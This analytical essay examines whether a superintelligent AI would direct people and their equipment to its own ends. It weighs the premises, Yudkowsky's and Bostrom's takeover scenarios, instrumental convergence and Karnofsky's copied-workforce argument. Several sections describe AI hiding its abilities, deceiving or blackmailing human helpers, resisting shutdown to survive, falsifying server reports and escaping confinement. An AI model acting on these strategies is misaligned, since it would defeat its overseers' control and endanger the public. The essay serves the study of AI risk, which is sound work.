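# Would a superintelligence use people and their tools, or be used by them?

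## What the claim says and what superintelligence adds to it

Superintelligence usually means a hypothetical AI system that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly all cognitive domains, including planning, persuasion, science and engineering. Some researchers fear that such a system could take control of the world from people if it were misaligned, meaning that its goals conflicted with those of the people who built or use it. A common objection is that software has no hands, while people own the factories, power stations and laboratories and do most of the work in them. The usual reply is that a superintelligence would use people and their existing equipment as its instruments. An instrument here is any person, machine or institution that serves another's goal, knowingly or not.

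A sceptic in Discover Magazine grants that an AI might con a few people, but argues that those people would then have to open a giant factory that ran entirely without human help, and that even a brilliant system could not restructure the economy overnight. Until robots do all the labour, the writer concludes, "I can't see how AGI gets hands". (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is a loose term for AI that matches people across most tasks.) *Stuxnet, not Skynet*, an essay that answers several well-known sceptics, describes newcomers to the debate who think the same way and focus on the computer's lack of arms and legs.

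*Superintelligence FAQ* (2016) argues that even a single program in a single supercomputer could be dangerous, because it would have all of human civilisation and technology around it to manipulate. This is a reply to an objection that compares the program to a lone human among lions. Humanity dominates lions, but a lone human with nothing to make tools from gets torn apart. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern neural-network research, similarly said in remarks reported by MIT Sloan that machines that cannot pull levers themselves "can certainly get us to pull levers".

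"Hands" means different things in these arguments. For the Discover writer, hands are machinery that works without people, so an AI would have to replace the workforce before it became dangerous. For Hinton and the FAQ, the existing workforce already is the hands. A great deal of work is already done on instructions from someone the worker has never met, so the objection fails in its crudest form. But this shows only that a bodiless system could get things done through people. Whether a superintelligence would do so, for its own ends and against resistance, depends on further premises, and fewer of these are part of the meaning of "superintelligence" than people in the debate often assume.

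### Definitions of superintelligence

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the mathematician I. J. Good described a machine that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". He reasoned that such a machine could design even better machines, since designing machines is one of those activities.

In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998) defined a superintelligence as an intellect that is far cleverer than even the most gifted people in nearly every field. He counted social skills and general wisdom among these fields, as well as creativity in science. A system that proved theorems brilliantly but could not persuade a landlord to offer a lease would therefore not meet his definition. He also excluded companies and the scientific community. They can do things that no individual can, but they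 are not intellects, and they perform much worse than one brain in many fields. For example, nobody can hold a real-time conversation with "the scientific community".

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom shortened the definition to an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest" (quoted in Vold and Harris, 2021, *How Does Artificial Intelligence Pose an Existential Risk?*). The shorter wording leaves open whether "humans" means the best single human or all humans together. On either reading, a superintelligence is far more capable than human-level AI, which is about as capable as a skilled person at most cognitive work.

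The book also distinguishes three forms that superintelligence could take, which *Superintelligence 5*, part of an online reading group on the book, summarises:

- A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only much faster. To such a system the outside world would seem very slow.
- A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects working together. It does best on tasks that divide into parts, and it improves with more members or better organisation.
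- A quality superintelligence carries out intellectual tasks that humans in practice cannot do at all, much as humans do things that other animals cannot. It need not be any faster.

Each form of superintelligence would deal with people differently. A fast mind that hired a contractor would spend most of its time waiting for replies. A collective could talk to ten thousand contractors at once. A system of higher quality might find a way to get what it wanted from a contractor that no human negotiator would have found. Bostrom thinks any of the forms could eventually produce the others, so the differences matter most at the start.

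The forms of superintelligence also have different benchmarks. In the Effective Altruism Forum's wiki, Pablo's *Speed superintelligence* uses a typical human mind as the comparison. Leo and Pablo's *Collective superintelligence* uses "any current cognitive system", which would include today's organisations. The word "superintelligence" therefore covers both a fast version of an ordinary person and something that far outperforms any existing firm or ministry.

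Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, uses the term "powerful AI" instead of "superintelligence". In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) he repeats a definition from an earlier essay. The system is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields. It has every interface that a human working remotely has, including text, audio, video, mouse, keyboard and internet access, and can use them to order materials, direct experiments and give directions to humans. It works alone on tasks that last hours, days or weeks, asking for clarification when it needs to. It has no body beyond a computer screen, but it can control existing tools, robots and laboratory equipment through a computer, and in theory it could design robots for its own use. The hardware that trained it can run millions of copies at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, though the physical world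 may respond more slowly. Amodei summarizes this as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

This description combines all three of Bostrom's forms and adds something that Good and Bostrom left out, a connection to people and machines that will act on what the system sends them. Amodei's definition includes the ability to direct a laboratory technician, so nobody has to argue separately that powerful AI could do so. The definition leaves open what the system would direct the technician to do and on whose behalf.

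### Four relations to people

A superintelligence could be directed by people, direct them, trade with them or do without them. Amodei's list of dangers touches on the first three. He asks readers to imagine a country of 50 million geniuses appearing around 2027 and to assess it as a national security adviser would. The country might follow instructions, as mercenaries do, and the danger would then come from whoever instructed it. It might impose its will on everyone else. Or it might take part peacefully in the world economy and still disrupt it by being so much more productive.

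The Discover writer had in mind a superintelligence doing without people. Slate Star Codex's *Ascended Economy?* describes a battery company that replaces its inventor with a design algorithm, its workers with robots and its chief executive with a superintelligent program. Each step makes sense as a way to increase profit. If the whole economy did the same, the result could be self-sufficient AI, which could keep its power, chips and machines running and replace them without human labour.

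Directing people can be hard to distinguish from trading with them, since a system that hires people pays them. In a trade, both sides can refuse, and the terms reflect what each wants. A welder who accepts a day's wage from an unknown client has traded his work for the wage. But if the client hid what the weld is for, and the welder would have refused had he known, the client has used him as an instrument for that purpose. Most of the disputed cases mix trading and directing in this way.

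One system can also have different relations with different people. A program that runs a construction business might obey its owner, give orders to subcontractors, bargain with suppliers and replace the bookkeeper. So a superintelligence could use some people while others use it. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) sorts expert opinion in a way that shows this. The "dominance doctrine" holds that whoever first builds superintelligence will keep control of it and gain overwhelming power over everyone else. The system would then serve its operators while controlling everyone else. The "extinction doctrine" holds that the operators will lose control too, either in a sudden takeover or by gradually handing over economic and political functions. The "replacement doctrine" holds that machines will take over many or most jobs while people stay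 in the economy, if only as owners and consumers. The fear behind the talk of hands is that the system will direct people while nobody directs it.

### The claim as five premises

Vold and Harris remark that writers rarely lay out the argument for losing control of AI step by step, and they supply a version of their own. It is possible to build an AI with a decisive strategic advantage over every other form of intelligence; people may be unable to control such a system; its intelligence does not fix its goals; and almost any goal tends to bring with it certain sub-goals that are bad for people. They conclude that it is possible to build AI that threatens humanity's existence. The claim about hands is narrower in subject and bolder in form, because it says what a superintelligence would do and by what means. It needs five premises:

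1. Capability: the system surpasses people in nearly all cognitive work, including planning and persuasion.
2. Agency: the system pursues goals of its own that its users did not set.
3. Reach: the system can send messages and commands to people and machines that act on them.
4. Usefulness: people and their equipment are, at least for a time, the cheapest means to the system's goals.
5. Strength: neither people with their best tools nor other AI systems can stop it.

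The conclusion is that, as long as people and their equipment were useful to the system, it would get them to serve its goals, and people could not prevent this.

Weaker conclusions need fewer premises. Capability and reach are enough to show that a system could get people to do things for it. To show that it would do so, the argument also needs agency and usefulness. Strength matters only once somebody tries to stop the system, and much of the harm people worry about could come before then.

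A superintelligence would have the capability by definition, at least under Bostrom's definition, which includes social skills. But that definition describes a single intellect, and superhuman ability might take another form. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* of Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* describes a world of separate services, each far better than any human at its one job. The service that runs presidential campaigns could not design a rocket, just as Photoshop can't run a spreadsheet. Such services would be tool AI, which answers or computes on request and does not act on goals of its own.

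Agency does not follow from the definition of superintelligence. Bostrom's "orthogonality thesis", one of the two theses on which Vold and Harris rest their argument, holds that a system's intelligence is logically independent of its goals. People usually cite the thesis as a warning that a brilliant system might have terrible goals, but it equally allows for one whose only goal is to do what its users ask. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* goes further and argues that a system could make some outcome much more likely without behaving like a maximiser of anything. For instance, it could run on a huge number of fixed if-then responses and never search for new ways to bring the outcome about. Amodei also separates ability from choice. He writes that his country of geniuses would have "a fairly good shot at taking over the world" if it chose to, and he calls the "if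 it chose to" part the key question.

Much of the disagreement about agency concerns a middle case, in which a system pursues a goal through many steps and chooses the steps itself, but someone else sets the task. Amodei's powerful AI is an agent of this kind. Hinton worries about such systems because he expects that one able to create its own sub-goals will soon find that more control helps with almost any goal, and so may seek control that no user asked it to seek. If an assistant is told to get a permit quickly and decides by itself to bribe an official, it already meets the agency premise in a small way. How often capable systems would do such things depends on how they are trained and can't be deduced from a definition of intelligence.

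A superintelligence's reach depends on its circumstances. *Superintelligence FAQ* describes a system that would still be a superintelligence in an airtight chamber deep in a cave, with no internet connection and only trained security experts to talk to. The FAQ calls it "possibly safe but definitely useless", because anyone who wants a cancer cure from it must carry out its instructions, and a mass-produced drug would let it affect millions of bodies. People who want to benefit from a system they have built are therefore likely to give it reach, but that reach comes from their decisions.

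Whether a superintelligence would find people useful depends on how much effort or resources using them would take compared with the available alternatives. *How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?*, on the website of *If Anyone Builds It*, suggests that a superintelligence might need no robots, only "a couple of assistants with access to a biolab". On that view, it would need little human labour, and only briefly. Greater intelligence may make people less useful to a system, since a more capable system could design machines to replace them sooner.

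The premise about strength depends more than the others on how superintelligence is defined, and this is easy to miss. Vold and Harris write that a superintelligence has a decisive strategic advantage over human intelligence "by definition", which sounds like strength, but in a footnote they distinguish their use of the phrase from Bostrom's. They mean ability well above the human level in the relevant domains, while he means advantages sufficient for "complete world domination". Having the ability is some reason to expect the domination, but it doesn't prove it. The computer scientist Ernest Davis, whom *Superintelligence 8* quotes, rejects the assumption that a large gain in intelligence must bring a correspondingly large gain in power. Some critics say that the definition assumes the conclusion here. The premise also depends on how strong the system is relative to other superintelligences,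 which the standard definitions don't cover. They compare the system only with humans, so they don't rule out a dozen other superintelligences with different goals and an interest in stopping this one.

### Three sizes of superiority

How much strength the word "superintelligence" implies depends on whether the system surpasses the best individual, people with their best tools, or civilisation as a whole. Good compares it with "any man however clever" and Amodei with a Nobel Prize winner, so both set the bar at the individual. Amadori and colleagues use the word both for AI that surpasses the brightest human minds and for AI that surpasses humanity's combined intelligence, which are very different assumptions.

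Suppose a system wants a factory built for a purpose the public would reject if it knew. The system needs a site, a permit, a loan, a grid connection and several hundred people to pour the floor and install the machines.

If a superintelligence surpasses only the best individual, it is a better engineer and negotiator than any person, but it is still one party among many. The bank, the planning office and the contractor's safety staff each examine the project with their own concerns in mind, and together they know a great deal that the system does not. It will probably get its factory roughly as a gifted property developer would, by paying, persuading and accepting conditions, which is close to ordinary trade. Usefulness holds easily, because the system needs the construction crew. Strength does not, because the bank can call in the loan and the police can close the site if the purpose leaks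 out.

A system that beats any one person may also run as a million copies. Amodei's country is dangerous largely because of its numbers and its speed, taking ten cognitive actions for every one the rest of the world takes. However, a commenter on *Superintelligence 5* claims, from a count of his own, that significant advances per scientist fell by three to four orders of magnitude between 1800 and 2000 while the number of scientists rose by about as much. Others in the thread answer that earlier scientists had picked the easy discoveries. The thread does not establish the cause of the claimed decline, but it gives a reason not to assume that a million copies of a genius would achieve a million times as much as one.

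Now suppose that the system surpasses people with their best tools. This is a much higher standard than beating unaided experts, and it rises every time the tools improve. The bank runs its fraud-detection software and the planning office checks the drawings with its own AI, but neither discovers what the factory is for. The system can now outwit the other side in any single dealing. People may still be able to stop it, because stopping a project often takes less understanding than working out its purpose. For example, a minister who has read none of the drawings can refuse every new grid connection in the region.

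A system that surpasses civilisation as a whole would have planned for the minister. It would out-think the bank, the government and the rival AI companies even if they were all alert and working together, so the strength premise is most plausible at this level. But the system's advantage is still in thinking. At first the others hold the land, the police and the power stations, and Davis's doubt applies to how quickly better plans could change that. People's usefulness to the system, which was secure when it was only the best engineer in the world, is now in question, because it might design machines that build factories with no crew. People would still have to build the first of those machines with existing equipment.

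## The case that a superintelligence would use people and their equipment

The best-known story about how a superintelligence would get that first work done appears in a few lines of *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008), a book chapter by Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Burden et al. (2023) write that most thinking about human-level AI was extremely speculative until about 2000. When he circulated a draft of the chapter, Yudkowsky (2006) wrote that he knew of no major earlier work on AI as a global risk.

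### How the argument developed

Yudkowsky imagines a mind that thinks like a person but a million times faster. It would do a year's thinking in 31 seconds, and a three-day wait for a parcel would seem to it like about eight thousand years. He argues that such a mind would not be harmless just because it could act only as fast as people carried out its orders. He compares it to a human civilisation locked in a box, able to touch the outside world only with mechanical arms that move a few thousandths of a millimetre a second. The people in the box would put all their ingenuity into finding the quickest way to build faster arms. He argues that a fast mind would do the same, and that it would have to start by relying on slow human hands.

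In his story, the system emails orders to commercial laboratories, which fill them without knowing what they are for. A courier company delivers the results to one person, whom the system has paid, blackmailed or fooled with a cover story. That person does the last step by hand, producing a crude first machine. This machine builds a better one, and so on until the system has fast equipment of its own and no longer needs the helper.

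The laboratories and the courier company do their ordinary work at ordinary prices, and only the helper does anything odd. So the system needs little skill at manipulating people, since it has to find just one suitable person among billions. It needs far more skill at engineering, because it has to design, with hardly any experiments, a working version of machinery that Yudkowsky knew only from the engineer Eric Drexler's theoretical analysis. Anyone who thinks that no mind could do this without years of trial and error will reject the story before considering whether the system could get people to do the physical work.

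Yudkowsky presents the story as one imaginable route and warns against trusting its details. Each added detail makes a story less probable, though people often judge the more detailed version more likely. *Updated thoughts on AI risk*, a post on the economist Noah Smith's blog Noahpinion, quotes a version that Yudkowsky wrote in 2022. This version keeps the online firms and the bribed or persuaded helper, but the helper now doesn't know that an AI is behind the request. Yudkowsky calls it his "lower-bound model", which suggests that he expects a real superintelligence to find a plan at least as good.

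This makes the argument hard to refute by attacking the plan, because a defender can grant that the plan would fail and say that the system would pick another. For the same reason, the plan is weak evidence that the argument is right. The argument rests on the general claim that a much more capable mind finds ways that people miss, which Yudkowsky supports mostly by analogy to chess and to humanity's rise over other animals.

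In the sixth chapter of *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom replaced the single story with a list of abilities and a sequence of phases. He names six strategically important tasks and says that a system which excels at one of them has the corresponding "superpower":

- Intelligence amplification: making itself more intelligent.
- Strategizing: planning for distant goals and overcoming intelligent opposition.
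- Social manipulation: recruiting supporters, talking its way out of confinement and swaying governments and firms.
- Hacking: taking over computers, money and infrastructure through security flaws.
- Technology research: designing new weapons, surveillance systems and other advanced technology.
- Economic productivity: earning money to buy influence, services and hardware.

A system need not start with all six, since one that is very good at improving itself could acquire the rest. Social manipulation, hacking and economic productivity matter most here, because they are ways of using people's property and work.

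In the takeover that Bostrom sketches, human programmers do most of the improving at first. Once the system is better at designing AI than they are, it improves itself until it has all the superpowers. A covert phase follows, in which it makes a long-term plan, hides its abilities and acts docile. If its makers have kept it off the internet, it talks them into connecting it or finds a flaw in their security. It makes money online, takes control of automated laboratories and persuades people to do physical work for it. The overt phase begins once the system is strong enough to drop the secrecy.

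During the covert phase, the system needs people to work for it without noticing what they are working on, so every recruit adds both labour and a possible witness. *the rational king*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the usual takeover story has the system make its riskiest move when it is weakest. A careful system would instead quietly make itself indispensable to existing infrastructure, because that is less risky. To everyone else, this would look like the normal world running smoothly. If the post is right, the covert phase would be very hard to distinguish from a successful product, which is alarming but also makes the claim very hard to test.

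By 2025, many AI systems already had the internet connection that Bostrom's system had to persuade people to give it. On the website for their book of that year, *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, argue that an AI isn't really trapped on its owner's servers as long as it can interact with users or the wider internet. They say it could do anything that a remote worker or a hacker can do from a computer, and could get people to do the rest. In their view, people who picture an AI stuck in a box fail to imagine it being even as resourceful as they themselves would be in its place.

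MIRI also means more by "superintelligence" than Bostrom did. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) defines it as AI that substantially surpasses humans in all capacities, including economic, scientific and military ones, which makes the strength premise nearly true by definition. But someone still has to explain how a system that only thinks better than people would gain more economic and military capacity than they have, and that depends on how it could get people and machines to work for it.

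### Channels of influence

Using only messages, a system could pay, persuade, deceive, threaten or simply ask people to act for it, and AI systems have already raised money and gathered crowds on a small scale. It could also operate machines over networks. Smith had earlier taken a narrower view, arguing that language models could only talk to people and so could destroy humanity only by convincing people to destroy themselves, which he thought unlikely, or by teaching them how.

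To pay people, the system would need money, a bank account and work that does not make the workers suspicious. It could earn the money by writing software, or steal it. Banks ask for proof of identity, so it would need a person or a company to hold the account. A supplier could take the money and deliver nothing, and the system could hardly sue without risking exposure. A bank that discovered who was really behind the account could freeze it. But banks look mainly for fraud and money laundering, and they would see no sign of either in a firm that pays welders the going rate.

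Persuasion needs no money, but it takes contact, time and some knowledge of the person. Yudkowsky and Soares cite the reaction when OpenAI switched off GPT-4o, a chatbot model that often flattered its users. Many users demanded it back, which surprised some OpenAI researchers, although the model had not been trying to recruit anyone. Yudkowsky and Soares ask readers to imagine what a smart AI could do if it did try. The episode is good evidence that people become attached to chatbots. It is much weaker evidence that they would make sacrifices or cause harm for one, because complaining takes little effort and these users only wanted a product back.

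A system might instead concentrate on persuading leaders. *What if AI doesn't quite go FOOM?*, a forum post whose title refers to a sudden leap in AI capability, suggests that a moderately superintelligent AI might model politicians well enough to steer them. This could work even if people had secured the key industrial resources. The main obstacle would be competing persuasion from a minister's advisers, rivals, party and press. Many of them would try to change her mind back, and some would have AI systems of their own.

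A superintelligence can use deception to get help from people who would refuse if they knew the truth. It needs a plausible client, documents that pass a casual check, and tasks so small that no helper can see what they add up to. People can defend themselves by phoning the supposed client, visiting its office, or comparing notes.

The more helpers a deception involves, the less likely it is to last. If each helper independently has a 2 per cent chance of working out the deception and reporting it, a secret with one helper holds 98 times in 100. With fifty helpers it holds about 36 times in 100, and with three hundred, roughly the crew for the factory in the earlier example, about once in four hundred. A better deceiver would lower the 2 per cent, and a crew that pours the floor of an ordinary-looking building may have nothing to discover. Even so, a plan like Yudkowsky's, with a single helper,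 is much safer for the system than one that needs a whole workforce to know the secret.

A threat requires leverage over the victim, such as a damaging secret or control of something the victim can't do without. A blackmail victim also knows he has an enemy and has a reason to go to the police, whereas someone doing ordinary work for an unknown client may never suspect anything. Threatening force is harder still, because the system must first control armed people or armed machines. So blackmail might work on a few people with rare access, but it is a poor way to manage the many workers on a building site.

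The easiest way for a superintelligence to use people would be to ask them. Computer programs already direct the movements of some warehouse workers, who follow the instructions because it is their job. Yudkowsky and Soares compare an AI with crime bosses who ran their empires from prison, which shows that someone who can only send messages can still command others. But a crime boss usually builds his organisation before he goes to prison, and his men know that he can have them rewarded or killed.

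An AI assistant in a company's software would also start with some borrowed authority, because employees assume its instructions come from the company. It could still fail if someone had to check its requests. A large order might need a second signature, or a foreman might call the office when a drawing makes no sense. Firms tend to drop such checks once a system has been right for long enough and the checks are slowing everyone down.

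To operate machines, a superintelligence needs access to them, by permission or by hacking, and the machines must be able to do the work. Yudkowsky and Soares think that software limits today's robots more than hardware does, so a smart enough AI could do a lot with existing robot bodies. They add that AI companies might put their systems in charge of whole fleets of robots without any prompting. The longer AI takes to become that smart, the more robots there will be for it to take over.

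Machines with no network connection are much harder for a superintelligence to reach, as are machines that run only while someone on site holds down a switch. A commenter on the newsletter Understanding AI proposes that only on-site operators should control repair robots, never anyone over the internet. The commenter thinks this rule would be affordable because one operator might run up to ten robots. A difficulty raised in the discussion is that the rule would have to hold worldwide against strong economic incentives. It would also leave other channels open, because a superintelligence could pay, deceive or simply ask the operator.

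The mix of channels through which the system uses people would probably change with its ability. Turchin and Denkenberger argue in *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence* that different kinds of catastrophe dominate at different levels of AI power. The channels may shift similarly, from the wages and contracts in the earlier factory example towards deception.

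### Why a system would use them

A system that could use these channels would not necessarily do so. In his chapter, Yudkowsky calls the leap from what an AI could do to what it would do the "Giant Cheesecake Fallacy", after the example of concluding that the future will be full of giant cheesecakes because a powerful AI could bake them. To argue that an AI would have a motive, he and others rely on instrumental convergence, the thesis that certain intermediate goals help with almost any final goal. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued for it in 2008 and Bostrom in 2012. A robot can't fetch coffee if it has been destroyed, so even a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee has a reason to survive. Money, electricity, information and computing power also help with nearly any goal.

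The thesis supports the usefulness premise because people currently run the power stations and the chip factories. A system that wanted to keep running, for whatever purpose, would have a reason to keep those people at work, and one that wanted more chips would have a reason to get people to make them.

But the thesis is about most possible goals, and developers do not pick a system's goals at random. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, presents the argument as needing two further premises to support a conclusion of catastrophe. The first is that, before releasing a system, developers cannot be very confident that they have trained a default tendency out of it. This premise rests on Bostrom's orthogonality thesis and on the claim that it is hard to give a system the goals one wants. The second is that a superhuman system that valued power would be catastrophic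 for humanity. Bales, D’Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini, in *Artificial Intelligence*, review this argument as "the Problem of Power-Seeking" and also present it as depending on certain assumptions.

In a 2016 exchange with Yudkowsky on Econlib, the economist Bryan Caplan said that AIs being "not automatically nice" is a flimsy reason to worry, because no creature or group is automatically nice. He found it plausible that AIs have a non-trivial chance of being dangerously un-nice, but only because many governments will make them so on purpose. He found this no scarier than the un-nice governments that already exist.

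Caplan's comparison works if an AI would be about as strong as a government, because other governments could then check it, but the strength premise is that nobody could. He is right that a lack of guaranteed kindness isn't a motive for harm. The argument depends on instrumental convergence for that motive, so it matters how much the thesis can predict.

### What Tarsney proves

Some philosophers doubt that power is a convergent goal, and earlier mathematical arguments for the claim relied on fairly specific assumptions about the agent's goals or surroundings. Tarsney's framework is more general. An agent faces a decision tree, a branching diagram of choices and chance events in which each path ends in one of a finite number of outcomes. Each plan the agent could follow gives every outcome some probability, and Tarsney calls such a set of probabilities a lottery. The agent assigns each outcome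 a utility, a number for how much it wants that outcome. It picks the lottery with the highest expected utility, which is the average of the utilities weighted by the outcomes' probabilities.

To represent ignorance about what the agent wants, Tarsney draws its utilities at random. The method of drawing them favours no outcome over any other, excludes no range of possible utilities, and has zero probability of producing an agent indifferent between all outcomes. An intermediate goal is convergent if a random agent tends to pursue it under every method that meets these conditions. Convergence is weak if the agent is at least as likely to choose the option that serves the goal as the alternative, strict if it is more likely to choose that option, and absolute if it chooses it with probability 1.

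Power, in this framework, is the range of lotteries an agent can choose from. Tarsney proves the following:

- If one position offers every lottery that another does and some more besides, a random agent is more likely to choose it. This convergence is strict but not absolute, because the agent may have no use for the extra lotteries.
- If a position widens the agent's range in every direction, the agent chooses it with probability 1. All-purpose resources such as money, energy and computing power come close to doing this.
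- Two ranges can also be compared by their extent alone, regardless of which outcomes they favour. If the smaller range would fit inside the larger after some outcomes swapped places, a random agent is at least as likely to choose the larger. If it would fit without touching the edge, the agent is more likely to choose the larger.
- No ranking that covers every possible pair of positions is convergent, even weakly.

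The first result covers survival fairly well. If an agent is destroyed, the only lottery it has left is over what happens without it. If it survives, it could usually get much the same lottery by doing nothing, and it has others to choose from. The second result implies that an agent would accept a small enough chance of a bad outcome to reach a position with a wider range of options in every direction.

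The fourth result sets a limit on all this, as an example with ten outcomes shows. Under the first option, the agent rules out one outcome and gets each of the remaining nine with equal probability. Under the second, it gives one outcome a 1 in 4 chance and each of the other nine a 1 in 12 chance. An agent that would be happy with anything except one disaster prefers the first option, because it can rule out the disaster. An agent that cares about only one outcome prefers the second, because 1 in 4 is better than 1 in 9. Without knowing which kind of agent is more common, we can't say which option a random agent would probably choose.

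Most real decisions involve trade-offs like this, as Tarsney acknowledges. A system that hires a building crew gains labour but gives up some money and secrecy, so it can no longer do everything it could do before. Instrumental convergence gives it a reason to want resources in general. Whether it would get them through people depends on what people cost and how likely they are to expose it, and Tarsney's theorems cover neither.

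The convergence thesis is more predictive for an agent with a good chance of absolute power, which Tarsney defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. An expected utility maximiser with absolute power could have whatever it wants most, so it could not prefer any other position. Near-absolute power is nearly as attractive, since small changes in the available lotteries make only small changes in expected utility. Most agents with a good chance of such power would be tempted to seek it unless they expected to do very well without it or seeking it would badly set back their other goals. Tarsney thinks the thesis may be of relatively little use in predicting how agents will behave in a world like today's, where even the most powerful cannot hope for anything like absolute power and trying for more is risky.

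This ties the agency premise to the strength premise. A superintelligence that people or rival AI systems could stop would be less likely to succeed in gaining power and would have less reason to try. The case for expecting it to seek power is much stronger if nothing could stop it. Establishing the strength premise would therefore also establish much of the motive, and undermining it weakens both premises.

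Tarsney does not argue that the goals of real AI systems will be close to random. Developers might give their systems values that make them averse to seeking power, or that make their power harmless. He also points out that one party can have power without reducing another's. If friends ordering a pizza would all accept anyone's choice of toppings, each of them has absolute power over the pizza. People compete for power when they want different things and won't give way. By the same reasoning, a system whose users did whatever it asked would have little need to take power from them by force.

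Tarsney thinks even a 50/50 chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power is more than enough to worry about. He leaves open how likely such an agent would be to try if its chances of success were limited and failure would be very bad for it. A system that still relied on hired helpers, any of whom might report it, could well be in that position.

### The chess analogy

A chess player facing a much stronger opponent can predict that he will lose, but not which moves the opponent will make, because anyone who could predict the moves would play at least as well. Yudkowsky uses this example to explain how people can foresee what a highly intelligent system will achieve without foreseeing how. It is also a reply to sceptics who won't worry until they see a complete takeover plan, since a person who could write that plan would not need a superintelligence to carry it out.

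The observation is correct about chess, and it fairly answers anyone who treats the lack of a detailed plan as proof of safety. But people can predict the loss because they have watched strong players beat weak ones many times under the same rules, and nobody has watched a superintelligence compete with a civilisation. The closest evidence comes from other games such as Go, where, according to MIRI, AI went in a year from never winning a match against the worst professionals to never losing one against the best. This shows that a machine's advantage can arrive suddenly and be overwhelming, at least within a game.

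Chess has fixed rules, and both players can see the whole board. Yudkowsky would say that removing fixed rules helps the more intelligent side. Humans did not beat lions and wolves by matching them tooth for tooth, he writes, but by inventing the battleground. People who think that intelligence is no match for a gun are talking "as if guns had grown on trees". He has a point, because a weaker chess player at least knows that his opponent can't introduce a new piece. But a new weapon has to be made after it is invented, whereas a chess player can make a move as soon as he thinks of it. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, note the sceptics' point that even the most brilliant ideas must go through procurement and production.

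Hidden information is harder to assess. Better poker players win in the long run despite hidden cards and a great deal of luck, but they need many hands to do it. A takeover attempt might be more like a single hand, because people who caught a system trying would probably not let it try again.

A commenter on Understanding AI argues that fast control can make up for poor prediction. The plasma in a fusion reactor is so chaotic that it would disperse in milliseconds, yet control systems that aren't very smart hold it in place because they react so quickly. Such speed would help a superintelligence where it controls machines directly, but much less where it has to wait for a building crew to finish a floor.

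Chess also gives both sides equal forces. A grandmaster who starts without a queen can lose to a much weaker player, and a superintelligence would start with almost nothing except what its owners had given it. Nobody knows how much intelligence it would take to make up for that. Unlike a chess piece, an accountant can refuse an instruction, ask for more money or call the police. The system would have to win using people and equipment that mostly belong to the other side, and its channels of influence are ways of getting those people to act.

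A weaker chess player can sometimes hold out for a draw by building a fortress, a position that the stronger side can't break into however well it plays. Nuclear deterrence may work similarly between states. Some analysts worry that AI could find and destroy a rival's submarines and mobile missile launchers. The political scientist James Fearon, as Rendall and colleagues report, argues that countermeasures could defeat such an attempt and that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome them. If he is right, greater intelligence doesn't win every contest. But a country's submarines, which protect it against open attack, wouldn't stop a system that was hiring its contractors and advising its ministers.

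## The case that no superintelligence is needed

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 post on his blog Cold Takes, that AI systems with roughly human abilities could kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone if there were enough of them and they worked together. He thinks Bostrom's superpowers would make this easier, but that the danger doesn't depend on them.

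Karnofsky leaves the question of motive for later. He asks readers to suppose that, "for some weird reason", people keep designing AI systems that coordinate to overthrow them, and considers only whether the systems could succeed. So he assumes the agency premise and argues for the strength premise without relying on the capability premise.

### From one system to 300 million workers

Developers train an AI system once and can then run as many copies of it as their chips allow. Training takes so much more computing than running a copy that the chips used for training could then run an enormous number of copies.

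Karnofsky supposes that the first system able to do whatever a person can do while working remotely arrives around 2036. He adapts his figures from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, who used comparisons with biology to estimate how much computing such a system would need. The unit is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation. The calculation goes as follows:

1. Training the system takes 10³⁰ FLOP in total, a 1 followed by 30 zeros.
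2. Running one copy takes 10¹⁴ FLOP every second.
3. Dividing 10³⁰ by 10¹⁴ gives 10¹⁶ seconds of running time.
4. A year has about 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds, so 10¹⁶ seconds is roughly 300 million years.
5. With as much computing as it used for training, the developer could therefore run about 300 million copies for a year each.

The number of copies that could run at once depends on how long the training took. The chips needed to finish it in a year could run about 300 million copies, and the chips needed to finish it in three months could run more than a billion. The number also depends on how much computing each copy needs, which Karnofsky puts at about a tenth of Cotra's central estimate. Using her estimate, the chips from the one-year run could run only about 30 million copies. But Karnofsky notes that using her central estimates throughout would raise the total, because they also imply much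 more computing for training.

Three hundred million workers would be over a thousand times Google's staff, over a hundred times the active and reserve members of the US armed forces, and 5 to 10 per cent of the world's working-age population. Karnofsky expects the number to grow quickly, because the copies could earn money to rent more chips and find ways to run more copies on each chip.

These workers have no bodies, so the objection about hands applies to them as much as to a superintelligence. Karnofsky expects people to solve most of the problem for them. Companies would involve the copies in high-level decisions because it would be profitable, and might put them in charge of cars, robots and military drones. The copies would mostly behave well and wait for a chance to act together, as a discontented population does before a revolution.

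Until then, people could destroy most of the copies by shutting down the few places where most of the servers are. The copies would therefore need property of their own, which Karnofsky calls an "AI headquarters". They could get a human ally to rent servers and buy land for them by offering money, making threats, or promising good treatment once the AIs were in charge. The site would legally belong to a person, so the authorities would have little reason to inspect it. Alternatively, the copies could falsify the information a company receives about its own servers, so that the copies seemed to be working hard for the company.

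### Weaknesses of a copied workforce

The estimate covers the number of workers but not how to organise them. A firm that gained a million capable recruits overnight would have to decide what each should do, in what order, and who should check the results. This is fairly easy with drones watching a city and much harder with engineers designing one product. Some copies could manage others, and much scientific research divides into separate pieces, so poor organisation would probably slow the workforce without making it useless.

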